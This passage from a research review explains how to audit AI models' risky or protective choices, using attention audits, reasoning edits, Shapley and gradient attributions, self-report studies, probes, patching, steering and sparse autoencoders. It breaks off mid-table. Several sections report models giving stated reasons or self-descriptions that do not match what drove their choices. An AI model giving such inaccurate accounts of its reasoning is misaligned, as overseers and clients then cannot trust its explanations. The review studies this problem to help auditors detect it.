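*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) allows a direct check on attention weights, because it reads them and edits the text in the same models. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, is built from everyday emergencies. In one, an e-book reader falls into five centimetres of clean water where a healthy Labrador is standing. The model can lead the dog out first or pick up the e-book reader first, and the other stays in the water for another minute.

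The benchmark has 285 prompts, 191 with animals and 94 with people, based on 34 such scenes. In each scene, the living subject faces little immediate risk and the object faces greater damage. Before testing, five reviewers checked every scene, and at least four had to agree on whether the subject or the object faced the greater damage. Nine models then answered each prompt four times at their lowest thinking effort, and four people answered each prompt once.

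Two sets of ten prompts, one neutral and one reversed, served as controls. In one main scene, for example, a cat jumps from a table onto a thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor. The neutral version replaces the cat with a rubber ball. In the reversed version, the cat falls from a high balcony and the cup falls into a padded box.

| Who answered | Main: chose the living subject | Main: did so at least once in four answers | Neutral: chose the fragile object | Reversed: chose the living subject |
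|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7% | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 36% | 95% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 17% | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18% | 42% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| dots3-note-prev | 32% | 74% | 85% | 85% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44% | 85% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 83% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Jev 1.13 | 79% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
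| People | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The controls show that the models rely on the physical danger, since they protect the cat when it is really at risk. They also rely on whether one side is alive. Jev, which picks between given options instead of writing text, chose the living subject in 79% of the main answers but always chose the fragile object when both sides were objects. Rewording the main prompts made no detectable difference in the four models Li and colleagues checked.

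Choosing the dog isn't necessarily a mistake, and Li and colleagues don't treat it as one. A child left in ankle-deep water for 30 seconds will almost certainly be fine, but there is a tiny chance of something terrible. The worst that can happen to a camera left in the water is that it breaks, which it probably will. Taking the child out first is the cautious recommendation because it gives great weight to the worst outcome.

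None of the 1,140 human answers put the living subject first. This result is also less surprising than it looks, because the reviewers' own preference for saving the object was part of the screening, which made scenes that divide people less likely to be included.

Most models chose the living subject less often with more thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 31% of answers with no thinking and under 3% at its highest thinking setting. Qwen3.5-27B still did so in 28% of answers with thinking on.

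### The attention audit and the edits

Li and colleagues tested whether the models had misjudged the risks. In eight scenes where models often chose the living subject, the researchers asked about the risk to each side separately before asking for the choice. Jev wrongly rated the object's risk as low in 39 of 64 conversations and chose the living subject in all 39. When it rated the object's risk as high, it chose the object in 23 of 25. Qwen3.5-27B with thinking on ranked the risks correctly in all 64 conversations but still chose the living subject in 37.

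Perhaps Qwen had stopped attending to its own judgement by the time it chose. To test this, Li and colleagues compared conversations that ended with the living subject against conversations that ended with the object. They measured attention from the point of decision to the earlier risk judgements, to the key physical facts and to irrelevant text, in 1,718 conversations with Qwen and 50 with dots3. (One of the Qwen conversations had no clear choice and dropped out.)

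The paper reports no stable loss of attention to the relevant facts. Estimated attention to the risk judgements was slightly higher when the model went against them, but every difference could have been due to chance. The paper reports "attention density" without defining it, presumably meaning attention per token, so it is hard to judge how small Qwen's difference of 0.0006 without thinking is.

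For each model, the researchers then took 96 conversations in which it had ranked the risks correctly and replaced its earlier answers with text of the same length that no longer said which side was at greater risk. They left the scene and the final question unchanged. In a third version, they reworded the original answers without changing their meaning.

| | Qwen3.5-27B | dots3-note-prev |
|---|---|---|
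| Attention to the risk judgements | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Chose the object, original judgement | 39.8% | 97.1% |
| Chose the object, judgement removed | 45.8% | 81.5% |
| Chose the object, judgement reworded | 38.8% | 91.4% |

Removing the judgement lowered the rate at which dots3 chose the object by 15.6 points. Rewording alone lowered it by 5.7, so the judgement's content accounts for about ten points. Removing the judgement had no detectable effect in Qwen, although the estimate is imprecise and a benefit of up to four points is still possible. The physical facts were still in the prompt, so Qwen could have used those. The attention audit had produced the same result for both models, and only the edit showed that dots3 relied on its stated judgement.

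The models' written reasoning often contained general rules, such as that living beings come before property, suggesting that these rules also influenced their choices. Li and colleagues stopped the reasoning partway, inserted one sentence and let the model continue. In four models (three sizes of Qwen3.5, and dots3), a sentence saying that protecting the living should take priority raised the rate of choosing the living subject by 19 to 38 points over a neutral sentence. A reminder that the object faced immediate damage raised the rate of choosing the object by only 0.7 to 5.2 points.

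This comparison favours the rule, because the rule practically states which choice to make, while the reminder only restates a fact. A fairer comparison would use a sentence saying that whatever faces immediate damage should take priority. The reverse edit is more convincing. When Li and colleagues replaced rules the models had written with neutral text, the three Qwen models chose the living subject 10 to 15 points less often, and rewording the rules didn't have this effect. The estimate for dots3 was similar but could have been due to chance.

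Qwen3.5 models that had received only the initial training on text chose the living subject about as often as the finished versions did (28% against 32% for the 4B model, and 33% against 37% for the 9B). This is evidence against the idea that safety training instils these rules. The justifications changed much more than the choices. In matched answers that chose the living subject, the share giving a general rule as the main reason rose from 33% in the earlier version of the 4B model to 79% in the finished one. The earlier version more often invented an extra danger.

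### Training a model to fear losses

Du (2025) argues in *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* that training can shift attention towards words that signal risk. The training counts a wrong answer 2.25 times as heavily as a right one, a figure borrowed from estimates of human loss aversion. Du reports that the trained models gave 34% more attention to words such as "might" and "possibly", and 28% less to words such as "definitely". Du takes this to mean that the training teaches models to prioritize signs of caution.

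The paper doesn't say which layers or heads these percentages cover, which prompts produced them, or how many prompts were used. It also gives no starting level, so the 34% rise could be from 0.010 to 0.013 or from 0.30 to 0.40. The cause of the change is unclear too, because the text attributes it to loss-averse training, but the figure caption compares a baseline with models trained by the full method, which has three other parts.

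Du adds a second measure, the sum of −p log p over the uncertainty words, where p is a word's attention weight. It rose from 0.267 to 0.342, and Du concludes that attention had become more evenly spread over these words. The sum can't show that, because it also rises when the words get more attention. If there were only one uncertainty word, raising its weight from 0.080 to 0.107 would lift the sum from 0.20 to 0.24, even though there would be no other words to spread attention over. To measure spread, Du would have to rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 within the group.

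Even a well-documented shift in attention wouldn't show that the new pattern makes a model more careful, since the training also changes the rest of the model. Replacing "might" with "will" in the same prompts and comparing how much the two models' answers change could test this directly. The behavioural results also need checking, because the reduction in loss-chasing (taking more risk after an error) is 24.3% in the paper's abstract but 52.4% in its results section. Most of the "risk" is that of saying something false or controversial, which is only loosely connected to advice about gambles.

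### Heads that attend where people look

If a model's attention heads focused on the same parts of a problem as human eyes, that might suggest that both use the same information. In September 2026, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues tested this idea in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* with 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. People saw seven icons in an abstract pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth (here B), while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each icon. The models completed the same patterns, written in words or symbols.

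In every model, the attention of heads that favoured the odd one out, such as the lone B, correlated with human gaze, at 0.37 on average. But these heads seemed to contribute little to the answers, since removing them did less damage on average than removing the same number of heads at random. When Pinier and colleagues instead removed the one-eighth of heads with the largest measured effect on the correct answer, accuracy fell 43 points further than after random removal. Other heads may have made up for the loss of the human-like ones, so the result doesn't prove that the human-like heads do nothing.

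The resemblance between people and attention heads may come from a shared focus on the correct answer instead of on rarity. The odd one out is also the correct answer in five of the eight patterns, and the correlation averaged 0.47 for those five and 0.12 for the other three.

The sequences contain no amounts, odds or losses, and nobody stood to gain or lose anything by choosing one symbol over another. The study therefore doesn't show whether models attend to payoffs as people do, or whether it would matter if they did. Answering those questions would require measuring people's eye movements and models' attention on the same gambles, and changing the amounts and odds.

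## Attribution scores and the model's own explanations

An attribution score is a number that assigns part of a model's output to one part of the input. Unlike an attention weight, it is calculated from the output. An auditor can use these scores to say how much of a model's advice to gamble came from the client's remark about risk and how much came from the payoffs.

Suppose a model recommends the gamble to the 62-year-old client with a probability of 0.90. An auditor takes out her remark that she is comfortable with risk, the favourable payoffs, or both, and gets these invented probabilities:

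| | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Without the favourable payoffs | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| With the favourable payoffs | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Together the two features raise the probability by 0.60. There are three common ways to divide that rise between them.

### Removal scores, Shapley values and gradients

The simplest method is to remove one feature from the full prompt and record the drop in probability. Removing the payoffs lowers the probability by 0.20 (0.90 − 0.70), and removing the remark lowers it by 0.50 (0.90 − 0.40). These scores add up to 0.70, which is more than the total rise of 0.60. The payoffs add 0.10 on their own but 0.20 when the remark is also present, so 0.10 of the rise requires both features, and both scores count it. Redundant features cause the opposite error. If either feature alone were enough to bring the probability to 0.90, both scores would be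 zero.

Shapley values avoid both errors. They follow a rule from cooperative game theory, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a jointly produced total among its contributors. The auditor adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's contribution across those orders.

| Order | Payoffs add | Remark adds |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs first | 0.10 | 0.50 |
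| Remark first | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The averages add up to 0.60, because each feature gets half of the 0.10 that needs both. In the redundant case, each would get 0.30. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

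A feature with a Shapley value of zero can still influence the model's output. If the remark raised the probability by 0.20 without the payoffs and lowered it by 0.20 with them, its Shapley value would be zero, because it is the average of the two effects. Attribution scores also depend on the scale. The payoffs get 25% of the total when the auditor uses probabilities, but 29% when she converts the same four numbers to log-odds.

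The third method uses gradients of the output with respect to each token's vector. Software with access to the model's weights can calculate them for a whole prompt at once, whereas removal needs a new run for every feature. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the prompt as written. If the model already recommends the gamble with a probability of 0.999, tiny changes hardly affect that probability, even when they are changes to the feature that made it so high.

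Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a baseline input x′, in which the features are absent, and averaging the gradient along the straight line to the real input x:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here f is the output and α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the real input. A token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its vector, and the scores of all the tokens add up to f(x) − f(x′), the total change in the output.

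The invented case shows how this works. Let p stand for the payoffs and t for the remark, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The formula

f = 0.30 + 0.10p + 0.40t + 0.10pt

reproduces all four probabilities. The gradient for the payoffs is 0.10 + 0.10t. In the full prompt, where t = 1, this is 0.20, the same as the removal score. Its average as t goes from 0 to 1 is 0.15, the same as the Shapley value. A real model won't follow such a simple formula between the end points. Halfway between the vector for "80%" and the vector for a blank lies a vector that matches no word, and the model never met anything like it in training, so its gradients there may say little about how it treats real prompts.

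### What it means to leave a feature out

All three methods compare the prompt with a baseline in which a feature is missing, so the auditor has to decide how to remove it. "Comfortable with risk" can simply be deleted, because the rest of the prompt still makes sense. But deleting the payoffs leaves "I can have for certain, or a chance of and otherwise nothing", and a model may respond to the broken sentence instead of the missing information. The auditor could instead replace the payoffs with a placeholder or with amounts typical of other clients.

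Shapley values depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the auditor replaces the remark with "nervous about risk" instead of deleting it, and the probability of recommending the gamble is then 0.05 without the payoffs and 0.20 with them. The Shapley value of the remark rises from 0.45 to 0.675, and that of the payoffs from 0.15 to 0.175, although the model and the client's own prompt haven't changed. The remark's score now reflects a comparison with a nervous client rather than with one who didn't mention risk. Deleting the remark doesn't provide a neutral baseline either, because a model may then infer the client's attitude to risk from her wealth or age.

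Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, shows how strongly the set-up affects the scores. The current version of the paper tests four recent open models on choices between flights, hotels and smartphones. In one question, one flight costs $200 and takes five hours, while another costs $350 and takes two. Mohammadi replaced every word with a placeholder, added the words back in different orders and calculated each word's Shapley value on the log-odds scale. For Meta's Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times received 11.2% of the credit. The other 45 pieces of the prompt received the rest, and the letter "B" in the instruction to answer A or B was the most influential piece.

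Much of this result follows from the choice of baseline, so it is weak evidence that the model largely ignored the flights. A prompt made of placeholders contains no question, so the words that turn it into one receive credit for that change. There are also far more of these words than there are prices and travel times. On average, a price or travel time received 2.8% of the credit, compared with 2.0% for each other piece of the prompt.

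Mohammadi therefore also reports the effect of removing each piece from the complete prompt. Removing a single price or travel time changed the answer several times as much as its Shapley value suggests, because the Shapley value also averages over prompt fragments in which a lone price means little. A one-sentence persona saying only that the respondent was a consumer cut Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to about 0.5, yet its share of the credit was about 1%. An auditor who wants to know what one client's advice relied on should look at the removal scores before the shares.

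Removal scores have a weakness too, because each describes a single wording of a question and the result may differ in another. Adding "only" before the cheaper flight's $200 price raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing that flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Mohammadi then made the same addition in 1,024 versions of the question, and the probability rose in 347, fell in 429 and stayed the same in 248.

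For financial advice, it makes sense to keep the question and the answer instruction fixed and score whole features, such as the client's age, her remark and the payoffs. This avoids most of the broken sentences and reduces the number of runs. Scoring three features takes eight versions of the prompt, while scoring ten takes 1,024. For a prompt of about 50 words, Mohammadi needed tens of thousands of runs, even when sampling only some of the possible orders.

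The guarantees behind Shapley values assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows which of them still hold when the output varies. In the invented case, an auditor who estimated each of the four probabilities from 100 sampled answers would get a standard error of about 0.04 on the payoffs' score of 0.15. The two scores would still add up to the estimated total if she used the same four estimates throughout, but generally not if she sampled new answers for every comparison.

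### Stated reasons and Shapley values in financial predictions

Little published work seems to apply attribution scores to advice about taking risks. Among the closest studies, *Shapley in Context* (2026) calculates Shapley values for the risk sections of American companies' annual reports. Others apply attribution scores to predictions about borrowers and firms, and two of these also compare the scores with the models' own explanations.

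AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, gave four small open models facts about a company, a loan or a financial employee. The models estimated the probability that the company would go bankrupt, that the borrower would repay, or that the employee's licence would lapse. The researchers calculated approximate Shapley values for 250 cases per task. They classed a feature's effect as positive or negative according to the sign of the correlation between the feature's values and its Shapley values, or as neutral if that correlation was within 0.1 of zero.

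In separate prompts, the researchers named one feature at a time and asked whether it would have a positive, negative or neutral impact on the task. The table shows how often the reply matched the direction of the Shapley values, averaged over the three tasks. Random guessing would match about 33% of the time.

| Model | Direction only | Direction with a brief explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
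| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

The three tasks had only 47 features in total, so a model that guessed could easily score anywhere between 20% and 47%. Only Gemma clearly did better. There were many mismatches even for the three most important features in each task, which should have been the easiest to get right.

Two ambiguities in the prompt cast doubt on AlMarri and colleagues' conclusion that the models could not identify the impact of a feature. The prompt asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task", not how the model itself would use it. A model could therefore have answered from general knowledge of bankruptcy, and that answer could be true of companies but false of its own predictions. "Positive" is also easy to misread. The prompt defined bankruptcy as the positive class, but a model might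 still call high profits "positive" because they are good for the company. In two examples from the bankruptcy task, models described their most important feature as positive although higher values lowered their estimates. This misreading would produce that result if the feature was a sign of financial health. Asking "Would a higher value raise or lower the probability you give?" would remove both ambiguities.

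AlMarri and colleagues suspect that words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names shaped the replies, and they suggest hiding the names.

The Shapley values are also an imperfect standard. To simulate a missing feature, the researchers filled in values from five typical cases, and they used only four random feature orders per case. Filling in values can create impossible loans. For example, someone who borrows $10,000 for 36 months at 10% interest pays about $323 a month. If the method changes the loan to $30,000 but keeps the monthly payment, the borrower repays only about $11,600 in total, and it is unclear how a model should assess such a loan. Better estimates would take a lot of computation, since this rough version already required about 1.3 million model runs.

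The same group got a more favourable result in a study of loans alone, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025). The models' explanations often matched their Shapley values for the two features the study examined closely. All three models' explanations described a high debt-to-income ratio as making repayment less likely, but in Gemma-2-9B high ratios seemed to raise the predicted chance of repayment.

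That study also compared the language models with LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees, and reports that they ranked the features differently. Some of the difference is probably not real, because a loan's sub-grade, such as B3, already contains its grade, B. LightGBM gave sub-grade an importance of 0.062 and grade 0.013, while Gemma gave them 0.046 and 0.079. Both may have relied on much the same information but attributed it to different features.

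### Reports of known weights

When a model's account disagrees with its Shapley values, it is hard to tell which is wrong, because nobody knows the true weights. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by training models to use weights they had chosen. They invented 100 decisions, each for a different character, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as floor area or ceiling height. A negative weight on ceiling height meant Macbeth preferred low ceilings.

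They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character that followed these weights. The weights never appeared in the training examples. Afterwards, the models made new choices, and the researchers estimated from these how heavily the models actually weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they would weigh each attribute. Those conversations didn't include the earlier choices, so the models couldn't work out their answers from them.

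| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the researchers chose and weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model used and weights it reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, but with reports from the model before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and reported, after training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row is the important control. The untrained models did worse than the trained ones, but they would have done about as well if the trained models had merely guessed what a typical buyer wants. The trained models' reports therefore contained information about the weights they had learned.

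A correlation of 0.54 is still modest. At that level, the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, compared with about 55% at 0.74. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the researchers estimated each set of weights from only 50 choices, and errors in those estimates lower the correlation. People don't do much better. Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation anyone has found between the weights people report and the ones they use.

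Training on correct reports also improved the models' reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had never taught them. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This test is closer to a client's situation, because the client's AI adviser has also picked up its weights from ordinary training. It is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about what a character such as Jean Valjean would want in a cereal could guide both the choice and the report.

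Both models are now old, and they were choosing between products rather than gambles. The reports also describe weights across many decisions. A model's report that it usually gives great weight to a client's risk tolerance may be correct even if it relied on something else when advising the 62-year-old.

### Models that describe themselves as risk-seeking

Plunkett and colleagues describe another experiment from 2025, this one involving gambles. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and others trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, then asked the models about themselves. The models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to take risks answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how it was inclined to choose between two lotteries.

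Researchers disagree about what this shows. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* holds that such an answer requires a model to have access to its own internal workings. Plunkett and colleagues allow a simpler explanation, in which training a model to take risks also trains it to call itself risk-seeking, without the model inspecting itself. Follow-up work makes the simpler explanation easier to believe. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that such self-descriptions can be produced with a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest change this kind of training can make to a layer's weights. A change that small could plausibly push a model towards both risky options and the word "risky". The paper also found that the effect was specific to one domain, so a model that describes its lottery choices correctly may not do so for its medical advice.

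Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' self-descriptions can change without a clear change in their behaviour. They altered the activations of four open models and measured their answers to personality and risk questionnaires and the risks they took in two games. Alterations built from descriptions of risk-taking people, or from general personality traits, clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but didn't clearly change behaviour in any of 40. Alterations built from the models' own choices changed behaviour every time but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers.

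So a model's self-description can be accurate after one kind of training and wrong after a different intervention. An auditor who asks a model whether it is cautious and checks the answer against its behaviour has to repeat the check whenever the developer changes the model. Even an accurate answer would describe only the model's general attitude to risk. It wouldn't tell the client which feature of her input led to the advice, such as her age, her remark or the $5,000.

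### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, unlike an explanation added afterwards. The inserted sentences in ProtectionBench changed which side models chose to rescue. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this influence more closely in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. The task has no gambles, but the best moves are known, so the researchers could tell when the model chose badly.

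To track how each decision formed, they stopped the reasoning at many points, forced the model to name a direction and recorded the probabilities of the four possible moves. On average, the probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through, though the rest of the reasoning could still have made the model more certain.

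The researchers then gave the model the grid from one decision, followed by the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model mostly followed the reasoning rather than the grid. Across 396 such pairs, the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the researchers cut the text. The move from the decision that supplied the grid had an average probability of 0.13 to 0.17.

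Okcu and colleagues inserted a single sentence claiming that the model's second most likely move was correct. That move became the most likely every time when the model's probability for its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the most likely move in only 9.6% of cases. Because the inserted sentence named the answer, this shows that the model follows its text, but not that it weighs reasons. The borrowed reasoning is better evidence on whether it weighs reasons, since the first tenth of that reasoning would mostly have described the grid.

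The "gap" in the paper's title is the expected value of the best available move minus that of the move the model chose. To calculate it, the researchers estimated where the model "believed" it was from its activations, and how much it valued each position from its moves. The average gap fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 after it, so moves became more consistent with the estimated beliefs. These figures are rough, because in positions held back for testing, the estimated values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after it, while guessing at random among the four possible moves would get 25% right.

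The model's answers to direct questions are easier to interpret. In three failures that the researchers selected, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Zheng's models likewise stated sound probabilities for a stock and then bought it more often than those probabilities justified. In the decisions where the researchers tracked six facts about the grid, the model's preferred move changed 682 times, but any of its answers about those facts became right or wrong in only 14 of those cases. Because the questions came in separate runs, the model might not have used these facts when it moved.

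### When to trust a stated reason

An auditor can test a model's stated reason by removing the input it cites. If the model writes that it recommends the gamble because the client is comfortable with risk, then removing her remark should make the recommendation less likely. In the invented case, removing it lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40. The reason is true but incomplete, because removing the payoffs also lowers the probability, to 0.70.

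Omissions are harder to catch than false reasons, because the auditor has to think of features that the model's explanation leaves out. If a model's advice shifts when a question mentions failure instead of success, or when a client adds that she is a woman, its explanation is unlikely to include the wording or the client's gender. The auditor can detect these influences only by editing the prompt and checking whether the advice changes.

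If the reason appears before the recommendation, the auditor can edit the reason too. ProtectionBench did this with the risk judgements of two models, and only one model detectably relied on what it had written.

Without such tests, a stated reason deserves some trust when researchers have compared the same model's reports with its measured weights on similar decisions, as Plunkett and colleagues did for choices between products. No study described here includes such a comparison for advice about gambles or investments. A fluent explanation or a sound reason can't replace that comparison. For example, "The gamble is worth $500 more on average" is true whether the client is nervous or bold. If a model gives that reason to the bold client but tells the nervous one to take the sure sum, the $500 difference can't fully explain its recommendations.

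## Interventions on internal activations

A model's account of its reasons can be wrong, but researchers who have its weights don't have to rely on that account. They can record the activations the model computes for the client's question, change them, and see whether the recommendation changes. The three main tools are probes, which read a quantity from an activation, activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations.

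### Reading, copying and adding

To build a probe for the client's chance of winning, a researcher writes many versions of her prompt with chances from 5% to 95%, records the activation h at one token and layer, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

w · h + b ≈ chance of winning

If the formula also works on new prompts, the activation contains the information, but the recommendation may still not depend on that information, as Walsh and Barkett found with Gemma's wagers.

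Patching tests for that dependence. On the client's prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, with its 80% chance of $5,000, and save the activation at the token "80" in every layer.
2. Run it on the same prompt with "20" in place of "80". The gamble is now worth $1,000 on average, far less than the sure $3,500.
3. Run the "20%" prompt again, but at one layer replace the activation at "20" with the saved one, and let the model finish.
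4. Compare the log-odds of "gamble" in the three runs.

The share of the effect that the patch restores is

(patched − "20%" run) / ("80%" run − "20%" run)

In this invented example, the log-odds are 2.0 for the "80%" prompt and −4.0 for the "20%" prompt.

| Activation copied into the "20%" prompt | Log-odds of "gamble" | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 0% |
| Odds token, layer 2 | 1.7 | 95% |
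| Odds token, layer 20 | −3.7 | 5% |
| Last token, layer 20 | 1.4 | 90% |

In layer 2, the activation at the odds token contains little besides the number, so patching it is almost the same as editing the prompt. By layer 20, later tokens already carry information about the number, so patching the odds token has little effect. The last token's activation now contains much of the model's answer, and copying it transfers that answer regardless of what it was based on. The 90% therefore shows that the model has formed a decision by then, but not how it reached it.

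A token's position also limits what its activation can contain. These models compute each activation only from the tokens up to that point. In the client's prompt, "80%" comes before "$5,000", so the activation at "80" can't contain the gamble's expected value.

Steering doesn't need a second prompt. If u is a direction of length 1 and d is the dose, the researcher replaces h with

h + d × u

and, to remove the direction instead, with

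h − (h · u) × u

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations. The vector can come from a probe's weights or from the average difference between activations in two kinds of prompt. Patching uses activations that the model computed for some prompt, but adding a large vector can produce activations that no prompt would. Testing random vectors of the same length is therefore important, because it shows how much an arbitrary change of that size affects the answers.

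### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation seldom has a clear meaning, because a model spreads each property over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activation as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero:

s = max(0, E h + a)

h ≈ D s + c

Here E, D, a and c are learned, and each entry of s is a sparse feature. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct h accurately from few active entries. Ideally, each sparse feature represents one recognisable property, such as a recent loss.

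A sparse feature that is active whenever a model takes risks may, like a probe, only track something that accompanies risk-taking, such as a low balance. The sparse autoencoder also reconstructs the activation only approximately, so its features may leave out the part that causes the choice.

### The slot machine

The conclusion of *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) changed between versions, which shows how much this distinction matters. The researchers gave models $100 and a slot machine that pays three times the bet with a probability of 30%. Each dollar bet returns 90 cents on average, so never playing maximises expected value. In each round, the model could stop or bet, and the bet was either fixed at $10 or chosen by the model, from $5 up to a limit. The researchers combined these two betting rules with 32 prompts, made by including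 or leaving out each of five extra instructions, and ran 50 games for each combination.

The revised version covers six models, all now old, and adds an investment game with three gambles and a safe exit. Each gamble loses 10% on average, but some are much more variable than others. The table shows how often the models went bankrupt.

| Model | Slots, $10 bets | Slots, own choice of bet | Investments, no goal | Investments, self-set goal |
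|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bet size, but the comparison with fixed $10 bets exaggerates the effect. Losing $100 in $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, and the models played only two to nine on average, so they could hardly go bankrupt. When both conditions had the same cap on bets, choosing the bet size still raised GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcy rate by 11 to 18 percentage points.

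In the other condition, the prompt included an instruction to set a target amount and base decisions on it. In the investment game, this raised the bankruptcy rate by an average of 17 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the four commercial models. In the slot machine game, it also strongly affected Gemma. Across 50 decisions with each prompt, Gemma's average bet rose from 5% to 22% of its balance, and the share of decisions in which it stopped fell from 64% to 6%.

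Large bets can be rational for a player who has a target. Suppose she has $100 and must reach $200 on this machine. If she always bets just enough to reach $200 with one win, or bets everything when she has too little for that, she succeeds about 45% of the time. With $5 bets she succeeds about 11% of the time, because she plays many more rounds and loses a little on average in each. A model that bets heavily after setting a target may therefore be following its instructions sensibly, even if it often goes bankrupt as a result. In the paper's first version, the instruction is an explicit goal of doubling the money to $200. In the revision, the model is told to set its own target, but the reported bankruptcy rates for the four commercial models are the same. The released prompts are therefore worth checking before repeating the experiment.

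In a further edit, Lee and colleagues told five models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once maximises expected value. The average gap in bankruptcy rates between free and fixed bets fell from 22.0 to 8.2 percentage points. Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of games when it could choose its bets, so this information only partly determined its choices.

### What the sparse features did

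In the first version of the paper, Lee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features per layer to study Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the model's final decisions in 211 games that ended in bankruptcy with those in 6,189 games that it chose to stop, and found 3,365 features that differed clearly between the two groups. They then set individual features to their average value in one group or the other and had the model decide again. They reported that 441 of these features changed its behaviour. Setting the "safe" features to their safe values raised the rate of stopping by about 29 percentage points, and they concluded that sparse features directly control risk-taking.

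That estimate is probably too high. With 30 trials per condition, chance alone can easily move a stopping rate by 10 points or more, and the researchers averaged the effects of sparse features they had selected for having significant effects. Bankrupt games also end at a low balance, so some differences between the groups may reflect the balance instead of a tendency to take risks.

The revision tests separately whether internal features predict the model's bets and whether changing those features changes the bets. Lee and colleagues first fitted a formula that used the 200 most predictive sparse features in layer 22 to predict what share of its balance the model would bet. After they removed the effects of the balance and the round number, the formula explained 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma's slot-machine bets and 11% in Llama's. For Gemma, the record of the game alone explained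 14%, and the record and sparse features together explained 20%, so the features contained a little information about risk that was not in the record.

Such scores are easy to inflate. Lee and colleagues got a score of 0.78 for predicting loss-chasing in one Llama task when they removed the effect of the balance using all the games, including those reserved for testing. The score was 0.29 when they used only the training games.

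They then tested whether the readout could change the bets by turning it into a direction and comparing it with one built from the model's own behaviour. To build the second direction, they adjusted the bets for balance and round, then subtracted the average activation before small bets from the average before large ones. They applied the directions in six consecutive layers, with each unit of dose equal to 3% of the typical length of an activation. The results for Gemma are in percentage points of its balance.

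| Direction | Change in bet per unit of dose | Distance from the average random direction | Change in bet when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
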